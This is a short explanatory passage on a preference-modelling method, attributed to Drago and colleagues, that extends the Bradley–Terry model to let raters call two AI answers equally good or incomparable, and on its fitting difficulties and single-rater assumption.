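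A single rater can also be torn between two answers, for example when one is safer and the other is clearer. Developers often discard such comparisons, but the method of Drago and colleagues keeps them. It extends the Bradley–Terry model to four responses (better, worse, equally good or incomparable). "Incomparable" becomes more likely as the differences between the answers vary more across aims. If one answer is 3 points better on both safety and clarity, the differences are the same and the rater will probably prefer it. If it is 3 points better on safety but 3 points worse on clarity, the rater is much more likely to choose "incomparable".

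This makes the model harder to fit. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more aims, no model that treats all four responses sensibly can have a convex fitting problem, so a program that improves its estimates step by step may stop at a poor solution. The method also assumes that all the responses come from one expert. If a safety-minded rater and a clarity-minded rater each choose confidently, neither will answer "incomparable", and their conflict will appear only as a split vote.
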